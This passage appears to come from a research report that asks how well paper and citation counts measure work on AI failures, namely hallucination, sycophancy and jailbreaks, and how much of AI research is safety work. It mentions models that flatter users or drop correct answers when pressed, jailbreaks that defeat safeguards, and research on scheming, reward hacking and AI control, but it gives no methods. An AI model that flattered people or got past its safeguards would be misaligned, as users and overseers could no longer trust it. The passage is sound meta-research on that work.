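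The lower figure matters more for counting papers because one or two people usually decide whether a paper belongs in a corpus. Two competent reviewers could report quite different totals from the same literature.

The experts considered deference to the user's position sycophantic whether it was explicit (an average rating of 1.13) or implicit (1.20). When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, they rated explicit forms 1.15 but implicit forms only 0.14, close to neutral. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while language that conveys deference scored 0.21. Papers on subtle flattery are therefore the most likely to be included in one count and left out of another. The sample was mostly academic (84%) and based in the United States (68%), so companies that build chatbots may define sycophancy differently.

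#### Work that a keyword search misses

Papers on whether models conform to a majority, or match the opinions of the person asking, may never use the word "sycophancy". Ye and colleagues' inclusion rule would exclude those papers even if someone recommended them.

Searching only titles, as was done for the Scopus count of hallucination papers, would miss more papers. One of the 70 papers, by Laban and colleagues in 2023, reports an experiment in which asking models "Are you sure?" after they answered led them to abandon correct answers. This is a standard example of sycophancy, but the title refers to a "FlipFlop experiment" and doesn't contain the word "sycophancy". The title of DarkBench, a benchmark with sycophancy as one of its six categories, doesn't contain the word either.

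The terms researchers use may change further. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* recommends that researchers who haven't measured how people perceive a model's output write "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead of "sycophancy". That would make the papers more precise, but if many researchers did so, counts of "sycophancy" papers would fall while the amount of research stayed the same.

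None of these reviews estimates how much it missed, which would take a further search for terms such as "conformity", "agreeableness" and "opinion matching".

### Jailbreaks and other attacks

Papers on jailbreaks either show how to defeat a model's safeguards or propose ways to strengthen them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted attack and defence papers across AI security as a whole, using the reference lists of 16 systematisation-of-knowledge papers (security conferences' term for reviews that organise existing research). Zhang classified each cited paper as attack or defence by its main contribution, and put surveys, benchmarks and datasets in a third group that was left out of the analysis.

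Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Only one of the 16 reviews is about jailbreaks. The others cover subjects such as speech recognition, facial recognition and model theft, so the total of 1,162 is a poor measure of how much jailbreak research exists.

The ratio also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review, on how researchers evaluate attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. Another review, on mathematical guarantees that a model will resist certain attacks, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If only that review is left out, the ratio rises to 1.92.

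Zhang supplements this with a set of 15 ordinary surveys, in which attack papers outnumber defence papers by an average of 2.15 to 1. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with five attack papers for each defence paper counts as 5, while one with the opposite ratio counts as only 0.2. Pooling the papers from all the surveys gives 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, or 1.68 to 1.

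The reviews specifically about jailbreaks give a better idea of the numbers:

| Review in Zhang's sample | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak survey, 2024 | 53 | 30 |
| Review of jailbreak safeguards, 2025 | 35 | 58 |
| Jailbreak survey, 2026 (Knowlton and colleagues) | 25 | 31 |
| Jailbreak survey, 2026 (Hakim and colleagues) | 41 | 8 |

The two surveys from 2026 both aim to cover attacks and defences, but one cites slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while the other cites five times as many attack papers as defence papers. Because surveys can differ this much, no single one can establish how the field's papers are split between attacks and defences.

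#### The apparent narrowing after 2022

In Zhang's data, attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap is widest in 2021. After 2022 both fall and the gap narrows. These changes don't necessarily mean that security research slowed down or that defence caught up.

Zhang warns against this and attributes the change to citation lag, the delay before a new paper gathers citations or appears in reviews. The dates of the reviews support that explanation, since 11 of the 16 came out in 2024 or earlier and could hardly cite work from 2025. Any review also takes time to write and peer-review after the search for papers ends. Zhang also acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviewers represent the field, which may differ from what the field produces.

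A more recent count seems to show a near balance between attacks and defences. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers work on the security of robots and other physical systems that run on large AI models. By 15 August 2026, its collection had 58 attack records and 61 defence records.

The balance between attack and defence papers depends on the inclusion rules. Among the records that deal directly with such systems, 50 are on attacks and 36 on defences, a ratio of 1.39 to 1. Another 22 defence records, but only 3 attack records, come from neighbouring areas such as autonomous driving or describe methods that could transfer. The survey is therefore weak evidence that defence has caught up. Its corpus also grew out of two earlier reviews and may share their gaps. Liu and colleagues say that their counts measure research attention, not the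 likelihood of real attacks.

#### Why attack papers are not effort on a fix

An attack paper shows that a failure exists. This can help with a fix, and Zhang accepts the argument that researchers need to understand how a system fails before they can defend it. But the researcher's time went into finding the weakness, and someone else still has to remove it. Attack papers make up 84% of those counted in the survey by Hakim and colleagues, so treating every paper counted as work on preventing jailbreaks would overstate that work about sixfold.

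Paper counts don't show the division of effort between attack and defence either. As Zhang points out, one success against one model can be enough for an attack paper, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without making the model less useful. A defence paper may therefore take more work. If it took 50% more on average, the 518 defence papers would represent more effort than the 644 attack papers. Nobody has measured the difference. Companies may also use defences that they never publish, which would make defence look scarcer than it is.

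Hallucination research is also split between describing the failure and reducing it, but a smaller share only describes it. Kazlaris and colleagues used 221 of their 329 eligible papers to classify methods, and the rest included reviews, benchmarks and supporting studies. In the review of code hallucinations, 58% of the papers propose a new method. Counts of hallucination papers therefore also overstate the work on reducing hallucination, but probably by less than counts of jailbreak papers overstate the work on reducing jailbreaks.

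| Class | Source | Corpus | Period | Count | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Mustaffa and colleagues | Titles in Scopus | 2023 to May 2025 | 513 | Includes general papers on ChatGPT |
| Hallucination | Kazlaris and colleagues | Several archives, plus references | To 12 August 2025 | 221 | Covers only methods |
| Hallucination | Woesle and colleagues | Three publishers' databases | 2015 to January 2025 | 125 | Excludes preprints |
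| Hallucination | Lamba and colleagues | Four databases, plus references | 2020 to 2025 | 30 | Selects representative papers |
| Hallucination in code | *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* | Preprints, conferences and journals | 2023 to mid-2025 | 38 | Covers one use of models |
| Sycophancy | Ye and colleagues | Four databases, plus recommendations | 2023 to 2026 | 70 | Requires the word "sycophancy" |
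| Sycophancy | Zhou and colleagues | arXiv, ACL Anthology and Scopus | Published 2026 | 26 | Small selection |
| Jailbreaks | Four reviews in Zhang | Papers cited in each review | Reviews from 2024 to 2026 | 25–53 attack, 8–58 defence | Reflects each reviewer's focus |
| All attacks on AI | Zhang | Papers cited in 16 reviews | 2010 to 2025 | 644 attack, 518 defence | Citation lag and choice of reviews |
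| Attacks on AI-controlled robots | Liu and colleagues | Two earlier reviews, plus newer work | To 15 August 2026 | 58 attack, 61 defence | Adds more defence than attack papers from neighbouring areas |

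## What share of AI research is about safety, and why do the estimates differ?

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to about 8%. Much of the gap comes from the years the estimates cover, because the best-known low estimate stops in 2023 and safety research grew quickly after that. Researchers also define safety differently. Broad definitions include almost any work on making AI systems reliable, while narrow ones cover only the alignment, misuse and control of highly capable models.

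### The main estimates

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks English-language research on AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, also roughly 2%.

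ETO's current data cover 2019 to 2024, and we can use its country figures to make a rough update to safety's share of AI research. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with authors at US organizations, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. It credits China with 459,932 AI articles, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.85 million AI articles overall. Safety's share would therefore be about 3%, though this is calculated from rounded percentages.

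Estimates from machine-learning conferences are much higher. One classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. A language model put 2,328 of them (4.2%) under AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which has not yet taken place, but adding it may not change the result much because the three conferences have had similar shares.

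*Whose Safety?*, which covers ten conferences including these three, shows nearly the same rise:

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences (*Whose Safety?*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% (9 papers) | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% (26) | 0.5% (34) |
| 2023 | 1.5% (101) | 1.5% (160) |
| 2024 | 4.2% (370) | 4.0% (580) |
| 2025 | 6.1% (744) | 6.4% (1,282) |
| 2026 | 8.3% (999) | – |

The two results are not independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of the papers in the larger corpus, and both classifications used DeepSeek models and almost identical classes. The match suggests that the method is repeatable, but a mistake in how the classes were defined would appear in both results.

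*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords and a model to filter 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and identified 6,442 (6.3%) as safety or ethics research. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, which is 2.8% of all the papers. Including the 609 that matched keywords from both fields would raise safety's share to 3.4%.

The keywords in that filter let through 11,831 papers, and the language model then rejected 46% of them. To check the model, two people judged 120 of the same papers. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate (111 ÷ 120), which isn't corrected for chance as kappa is.

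The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts "responsible AI" papers, a category that includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. A keyword search found 1,521 such papers at six conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024, and they made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences. Security and safety accounted for 641 of the 1,521. *Whose Safety?* lists 15,945 papers in total at the same six conferences that year, which would put security and safety at about 4%.

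| Source | Denominator | Years | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, calculated from country figures | All English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Three-conference classification | 55,794 papers | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
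| *Mind the Gap!* | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2.8%, or 6.3% with ethics |
| Stanford HAI | Papers at six conferences | 2025 | About 4% (calculated), or about 8% for responsible AI at the general conferences |

### ETO's definition and classifier

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making sure AI systems do what they are intended to do in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition reflects the fact that a system can perform well in the laboratory but badly once people rely on it. A paper on whether a program for reading X-rays still works with another hospital's machines would count.

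The definition therefore covers a great deal:

- robustness, meaning whether a system copes with unusual, corrupted or malicious inputs
- explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system gave a particular output
- unwanted bias in systems or their training data
- alignment with human values and intentions
- monitoring, testing and control of systems in use
- user training and other measures that affect how well a system works in practice.

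It normally excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most research on protecting privacy, and studies of AI research itself. It also excludes general improvements in accuracy. Papers on public policy and papers that rely heavily on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to qualify.

ETO could not have people read every AI article, so it trained a classifier in several steps:

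1. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre that runs ETO, labelled a set of articles as safety-related or not. They revised the definition over several rounds.
2. The team wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety, mostly using keywords. A commercial program, Snorkel Flow, suggested some of the rules.
3. They tested the rules on some of the labelled articles and kept those with a precision of at least 74%.
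4. The surviving rules together labelled a much larger set of articles, and a classifier learned from those labels.
5. After checking the classifier on a separate set, the team ran it on all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database.

This approach, called weak supervision, accepts less accurate labels in exchange for a much larger training set. The 74% is a minimum for each rule, not the precision of the finished classifier. ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces some false positives and describes all its safety figures as estimates.

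The team considered an article's publication year one of the useful clues for the rules. If a rule made recent articles more likely to receive a safety label, the classifier may have learned the same pattern, and some of the measured growth would then come from the method. ETO's description does not show how much influence the year had.

### The narrower definition used for conferences

The three-conference classification and *Whose Safety?* both put each paper in exactly one of four classes: safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; or a general class for everything else.

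*Whose Safety?* defines safety as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It classifies work on defending an image classifier against manipulated pictures as reliability, but similar work on a language model as safety. Research on social bias in a language model normally counts as ethics. ETO's definition of safety would include all three.

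The total also depends on how central safety must be for a paper to count. *Whose Safety?* first kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research, or 4.6% of the corpus. It then removed those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182, or 3.1%. This second judgement is the least certain part of the classification. When another model repeated it, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. One of the researchers then reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

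The total depends mostly on a few subfields:

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting malicious inputs) | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
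| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |

The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ considerably between the columns, but together they make up 25% of safety papers in both. The two classifications seem to match on which papers are about attacks but divide them differently between the two subfields. The small subfields are harder to compare. The fivefold gap in dangerous-capability evaluations could come from the 2026 papers, which only the first column includes, or from the extra categories for evaluations and audits in *Whose Safety?*.

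Some subfields are almost absent from both corpora. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, has 9 papers in the first column's corpus and 2 in the second's. These counts are a poor guide to how much work exists, because both corpora leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

### Why the estimates differ

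#### Years

The headline figures range from ETO's 2%, an average over 2018–2023, to the three-conference figure of 8.3%, which covers only the most recent year, 2026. For 2019–2024, safety's share of the combined conference papers is 1.9% (585 out of 31,566), while ETO's figure is about 3%.

When the years match, the estimate that looked four times higher is therefore lower than ETO's. The choice of years can more than account for the gap between the headline figures, but it doesn't explain why ETO's share is larger over the same years.

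#### Definition

A broad definition of safety is the likeliest reason. *Whose Safety?* includes a direct test of how much the definition matters. Its researchers took the papers that also appear in *Mind the Gap!*, where safety includes robustness, verification and the handling of uncertainty, and checked which class their own first stage had given them. Of the 1,882 papers that the earlier project had labelled as safety:

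- 27% were also safety under the narrow definition
- 31% were in the reliability class
- 32% were in the general class
- 10% were in the ethics class.

The definition clearly accounts for the papers in the reliability class. The general class is harder to interpret. The researchers say papers in this class use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which trains a system not to rely on overly optimistic predictions. But a language model had already screened these papers for relevance in the earlier project, so some of the disagreement is probably about individual papers.

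For ethics the two projects agreed on 81% of papers, which suggests that safety is the more contested term.

Two similar shares can describe different sets of papers. *Mind the Gap!* puts safety's share at 2.8% and *Whose Safety?* puts it at 3.1%, but most of the papers counted in the first figure would not count towards the second.

#### Corpus and denominator

The estimate changes little depending on which leading conferences are counted. Safety's share in 2025 was 6.1% at three machine-learning conferences and 6.4% across all ten conferences.

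ETO's corpus, by contrast, contains AI research of every kind. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, about a tenth of the total, apply AI to medicine. Few articles on detecting tumours in scans will be about safety, but all of them count towards the total used to calculate safety's share.

The overall share also depends on the mix of countries. Dividing ETO's safety articles by its AI articles gives a share of 4.5% for authors at US organizations and 1.5% for those at Chinese ones. Authors at Chinese organizations contribute to a quarter of the AI articles, so their low share pulls the overall figure down. ETO's *Documentation* notes that the database contains few publications in Chinese, so the share for China mainly describes its English-language work.

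ETO's broad definition of safety research raises its estimate of the share, while its broad corpus lowers the estimate. The available figures show only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run ETO's classifier on the conference papers alone.

#### What remains unexplained

Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Its keyword search found 168 such papers at six conferences in 2020 and 641 in 2025, or about 3% and about 4% of the papers there. *Whose Safety?*, which classified papers at three of those conferences, reports that safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the same period. In 2025, it found more safety papers at the three conferences than HAI found at all six.

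The keywords may capture older work, such as attacks on image classifiers, that the narrow definition excludes. They may also miss newer work or place it in another category. For example, interpretability is the largest subfield in both narrow classifications, but Stanford HAI has a separate category for transparency and explainability. The published totals are not enough to test either explanation.

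Missing papers are another possible cause. Only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that passed the safety screen in *Whose Safety?* appear among those matched with *Mind the Gap!*, partly because *Mind the Gap!* excludes the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. But *Whose Safety?* had confirmed 900 safety papers by the end of 2024, so the keywords probably also missed some from the years that both projects cover.

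*Mind the Gap!* reported that the safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers in its own test. The test papers came from the same surveys the researchers had read to choose the keywords, so the keywords probably find a smaller share of safety papers in general.

### Can safety papers multiply while their share stays flat?

Safety papers could multiply without gaining share, as papers on generalization did on arXiv, if AI research as a whole grew just as fast:

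**growth factor of the share = growth factor of safety papers ÷ growth factor of all AI papers**

If safety papers triple from 100 to 300 a year while all AI papers triple from 5,000 to 15,000, safety's share stays at 2%.

ETO's figures look like an example of this. Safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, slightly more than quadrupling, but ETO still put their share of AI research at about 2%.

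However, the 2% is an average over six years, five of which were also included in the previous edition's 2%. Such an average changes slowly even if the yearly share is rising fast. In the previous edition, safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while AI research as a whole "more than doubled", according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's yearly share therefore rose unless AI research also quadrupled. If AI research grew by a factor of 2.5, the share rose by two-thirds.

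The newer country figures also show safety's share of AI articles rising. From 2019 to 2024, the number of articles with US authors grew by 66% for safety and 35% for AI overall. For China, the increases were 365% and 119%. Safety's yearly share therefore rose by about a fifth in the United States and roughly doubled in China.

ETO's editions cannot be used as a time series. The share of safety articles with US authors fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third, even though each edition shares five of its six years with the one before. Real changes in who publishes could hardly produce such a steep fall. ETO says it has improved its data on authors' affiliations, which probably explains much of the drop. Changes to the database could also account for part of the apparent rise in safety's share from 2% to 3%.

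Stanford HAI's data are a better example of rapid growth with a flat share. Responsible-AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, a factor of 4.6, while their share at the general conferences stayed at about 8%, apart from a fall at one of them in 2025. The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by a factor of 4.5 over the same years, so nearly all of the increase in responsible-AI papers matched the growth of the conferences.

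### What a safety share leaves out about particular failures

Safety's share of AI research is a poor measure of work on hallucination, because the schemes disagree about whether hallucination belongs to safety at all:

| Scheme | Hallucination | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Can count, but less likely if a paper mainly reports benchmark gains | Count, as malicious inputs |
| Three-conference classification | Normally in the separate truthfulness class | Count, under red-teaming and related subfields |
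| *Whose Safety?* | Normally in the separate truthfulness class | Count, as attacks on language models |
| *Mind the Gap!* | "Truthfulness" is a keyword, "hallucination" is not | "Jailbreaking" is a keyword |
| Stanford HAI | No category of its own among the four it counts | Likely to count under security and safety |

Stanford HAI lists factuality and truthfulness as a dimension of responsible AI, but its paper counts cover only privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. A paper on hallucination is therefore counted only if its wording matches one of those topics.

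Counting hallucination papers as safety research, or excluding them, could change the safety total considerably. The earlier estimate of roughly 1,900 arXiv papers on hallucination up to March 2025 is close to the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference classification, which covered eight years, although the two numbers cannot be added because they come from different corpora. If researchers switched from hallucination to red-teaming, safety's share under the narrow definition would rise even if the total effort on AI failures stayed the same.

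Sycophancy is harder to classify because neither ETO's definition nor the keyword list in *Mind the Gap!* mentions it by name. Under the narrow definition, a paper on training a model not to flatter its users could count as alignment training, while a paper on models that abandon correct answers under pressure could fall under the truthfulness class. A review of sycophancy research would include both papers, but only the first would count toward safety's share.

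## What do citation counts add to paper counts?

Citation counts show which papers other researchers notice and refer to. Paper counts can't show this, because they give every paper the same weight. However, citations are a worse measure of effort. A small number of papers also receive a large share of citations, so one missing or irrelevant paper can change a citation total far more than it would change a paper count.

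### What a citation records

Each citation adds one to a paper's citation count, whatever the reason for it. A researcher writing about a new defence against jailbreaks might cite one paper because she uses its code, a second to show that jailbreaks are a problem, a third to argue that its results are wrong, and a fourth because everyone in the field cites it.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and cite only a small fraction of the relevant sources. Criticism can also make a paper look influential. According to *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, papers that attract criticism have a high impact. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* describes a bandwagon effect, in which researchers cite a paper because many others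 already have.

For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched Semantic Scholar for hallucination papers and got about 37,100 results, but most mentioned hallucination in the abstract only as background. Many of those papers presumably cite hallucination research without adding to it.

Citation counts measure attention more closely than effort. Adding a reference takes about a minute, whether the cited work took a week or a year. Citations also come after that work is finished, so a rise in citations to sycophancy papers doesn't show that more people are working on sycophancy, only that more people refer to those papers.

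### Skew, age and field

Most papers receive few citations. In psychology, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of articles get five or fewer within three years, and only 1.3% get more than 50. The average can therefore be far from a typical paper's count. If nine papers have 2 citations each and a tenth has 482, the average is 50 and the median is 2.

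Skew also makes search errors more serious in citation counts. The earlier Scopus search for hallucination papers wrongly included a general paper on ChatGPT in education, which adds one to the paper count but 2,313 to the citation count.

ETO found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles generally. Safety made up about 2% of AI articles, so it received about 3.5% of the citations (2% × 28 ÷ 16). The higher average could mean that the typical safety article gets more citations, or that a few highly cited ones raise the figure.

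The age of the articles probably doesn't explain this gap. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, but safety articles are likely to be younger on average because safety research seems to have grown faster than AI research as a whole. ETO accounts for age more directly by defining top-cited articles as the most-cited 10% from each publication year. Authors at American organizations contributed to 44% of the top-cited safety articles but 30% of all safety articles.

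Citation habits also differ between fields. Specialists in research measurement often adjust for this, and for age, with field normalisation:

**normalised score = a paper's citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year**

Normalising by field gives a paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 15 a score of 2, the same as a paper with 10 citations in a field that averages 5. ETO's figures of 28 and 16 are not normalised, and AI articles as a whole include many on applications such as medicine, so differences between fields could explain some of the gap.

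Normalisation is harder to apply to failure classes. If we treated hallucination and sycophancy as separate fields, each would have an average score of exactly 1, so comparing the averages would be useless. We would have to measure both against a wider group, such as all language-model papers from the same year.

### Company papers and the effect of one omission

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative-AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It used fractional counting for both papers and citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. These figures cover all generative-AI research, not only safety research.

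Every company averaged more citations per paper than any university. The lowest company average was 32, for Microsoft, and the highest university average was 30, for the University of Washington. Very popular papers probably account for much of the difference. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being in the top 1% by citations, compared with at most 2% for a university paper.

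The individual totals are much less secure. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with 17,709 citations, but they note in a footnote that one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing. Their dataset has an earlier version under another title, with no citations recorded. Adding the missing citations gives:

**17,709 + 13,000 = 30,709, an increase of 73%**

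Including those citations also moves OpenAI from below Stanford University, which has 19,701 citations, to 56% above it. The average for all company papers would rise only from 78 to about 87, so the broader finding still holds. The omission would hardly affect a paper count, since OpenAI has 64 papers after fractional counting.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for groups of keywords, two of which are close to failure classes:

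| Keyword group | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors, factual errors) | 52 | 1,253 | 24 |
| Behaviour (sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness, reward hacking) | 22 | 779 | 35 |

The accuracy group has 2.4 times as many papers as the behaviour group but only 1.6 times as many citations. Six company papers account for 581 of the behaviour group's 779 citations. One additional paper with 500 citations would give the behaviour group more citations than the accuracy group, so we can't tell from these totals which kind of failure gets more attention.

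### Surveys and benchmarks

A survey can take citations away from the research it describes. An author who needs a sentence of background on jailbreaks can cite one survey instead of the twenty studies it covers. The survey gains one citation and the studies gain none, so the total for jailbreaks is lower than if the author had cited the studies directly.

Some research papers come to be cited as summaries of earlier work. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. That paper had more than 6,000 citations, and they infer that it had become the "go-to summary" of early work on the subject.

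Benchmarks also gain citations through use, because researchers normally cite a benchmark when they test a model on it. Chu and colleagues examined 31 benchmark papers on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). They measured adoption by citations to find out why researchers choose some benchmarks over others.

Among the benchmarks, citations were associated with prominent authors and with code that ran without changes, but not with higher coding standards. Only 39% of the benchmarks' code repositories ran without changes. A popular benchmark can therefore be hard to use, and researchers may repair it in different ways and get results that aren't comparable.

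### Concentration in large fields

Citations become more concentrated as a field grows. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical and electronic engineering, the shares changed as follows:

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
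| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who can't keep up with new papers rely on well-known ones to make sense of the field. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers receive about as many citations each year as the year before, while those just outside the top 1% lose about 17% a year. The effect of field size remained after Chu and Evans accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

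If AI research follows this pattern, a failure class with famous early papers could keep gaining citations after researchers have moved on to other problems. Work on a newer failure could grow quickly but add little to the citation totals. But AI may replace its best-known papers faster than other fields do. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) estimates that nine years of papers at the ICLR conference span three to five generations of research topics.

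### Do reliable papers get more citations?

In the best-known study of citations and replication, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The study examined 80 papers from psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had repeated. Only 12% of the citations made after the failed replications acknowledged the failure.

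Raff (2022) disputed this result in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* He could not reproduce the original selection of 80 papers, so he used all 139 records in the data and reran the analysis in six ways. Papers that failed to replicate did not receive more citations in any version. Some versions showed no relationship, and others showed a strong advantage for papers that replicated. Raff attributes the differences to pooling fields with different citation rates. If most of the papers that replicated come from a highly cited field, replicable papers will appear to attract more citations even if replicability makes no difference.

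When Raff modelled the fields separately, he found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science, but a positive one in medicine. In a separate analysis of machine learning, papers that other researchers could reproduce received more citations, as did papers with public code. The machine-learning result is the most relevant to AI failures, but many of the papers analysed had interested Raff personally, so they may not be typical of the field.

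Papers seem to lose citations after a failed replication, though slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated a 14% fall in citations. Even if the failed replications caused all of that fall, the papers kept most of their citations. A high citation total for hallucination research would therefore be weak evidence that its methods work.

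### Invented references

Some references point to papers that don't exist, often because an author used a language model to find sources and didn't check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, two other preprint archives and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The audited papers date from 2020 to August 2025, and for the rest of 2025 they assumed the trend continued.

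Zhao and colleagues looked for references whose titles matched nothing in the main databases. Some references failed to match even before language models were common, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase above that level. On arXiv, the increase reached 0.39% of references by August 2025, and it was higher in computer science than in most fields.

Another audit found far fewer invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a study led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which identified just over 4,000 among 97.1 million references. That is about 0.004%, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz's figure is an average that starts in 2023, when invented references were rarer, but this can't explain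 all of the roughly sixtyfold gap. His team tried to confirm individual fabrications and may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues estimated an overall excess, which may include some ordinary errors.

Even the higher estimate is too small to reverse most comparisons between failure classes. An invented title adds nothing to the citation count of any real paper on hallucination or jailbreaks, though it could lower a count by replacing a genuine reference. If 1% of the references to one class disappeared this way, a total of 1,000 would fall to 990, which would reverse a comparison only if two classes were almost level. By contrast, the single omission from OpenAI's total changed it by 73%.

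The real papers that language models recommend could cause a larger distortion. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers with invented references, the genuine references also tended to be to work by productive and highly cited authors. If many researchers rely on such recommendations, citations will shift towards failure classes that famous authors already study, and checks for invented titles will not detect the shift.

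### Tracing which methods later work builds on

Citation data are most useful for following the links between papers. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, counted how often papers in that set cited one another. These counts show which work the field depends on and leave out citations from unrelated fields. The study also found almost no correlation between the number of papers from a country and their median citations. Eleven countries are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result suggests that the two counts measure different things.

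Toner and Acharya used citation links to find safety research that a keyword search would miss. From a map that groups papers by their citations, they picked 42 groups in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers. A relevant paper with none of the keywords could be included if its citations placed it among other safety papers. In the interpretability groups, a 2014 paper on the inner workings of image-recognition models had more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper, so it was probably a starting point for later work.

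The same approach could improve the counts of sycophancy papers, since a relevant study that never uses the word probably cites earlier papers that do. Someone would still have to read the sentences around those citations to tell whether the study builds on the earlier methods or only mentions them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* avoided this problem by mapping which researchers write papers together, on the grounds that citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence.

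## How much of the AI companies' work goes unpublished?

Outsiders can count AI companies' work on failures only when the companies publish it. The evidence suggests that companies hold back a substantial amount, and that the amount varies by company, year and topic.

### What the companies publish

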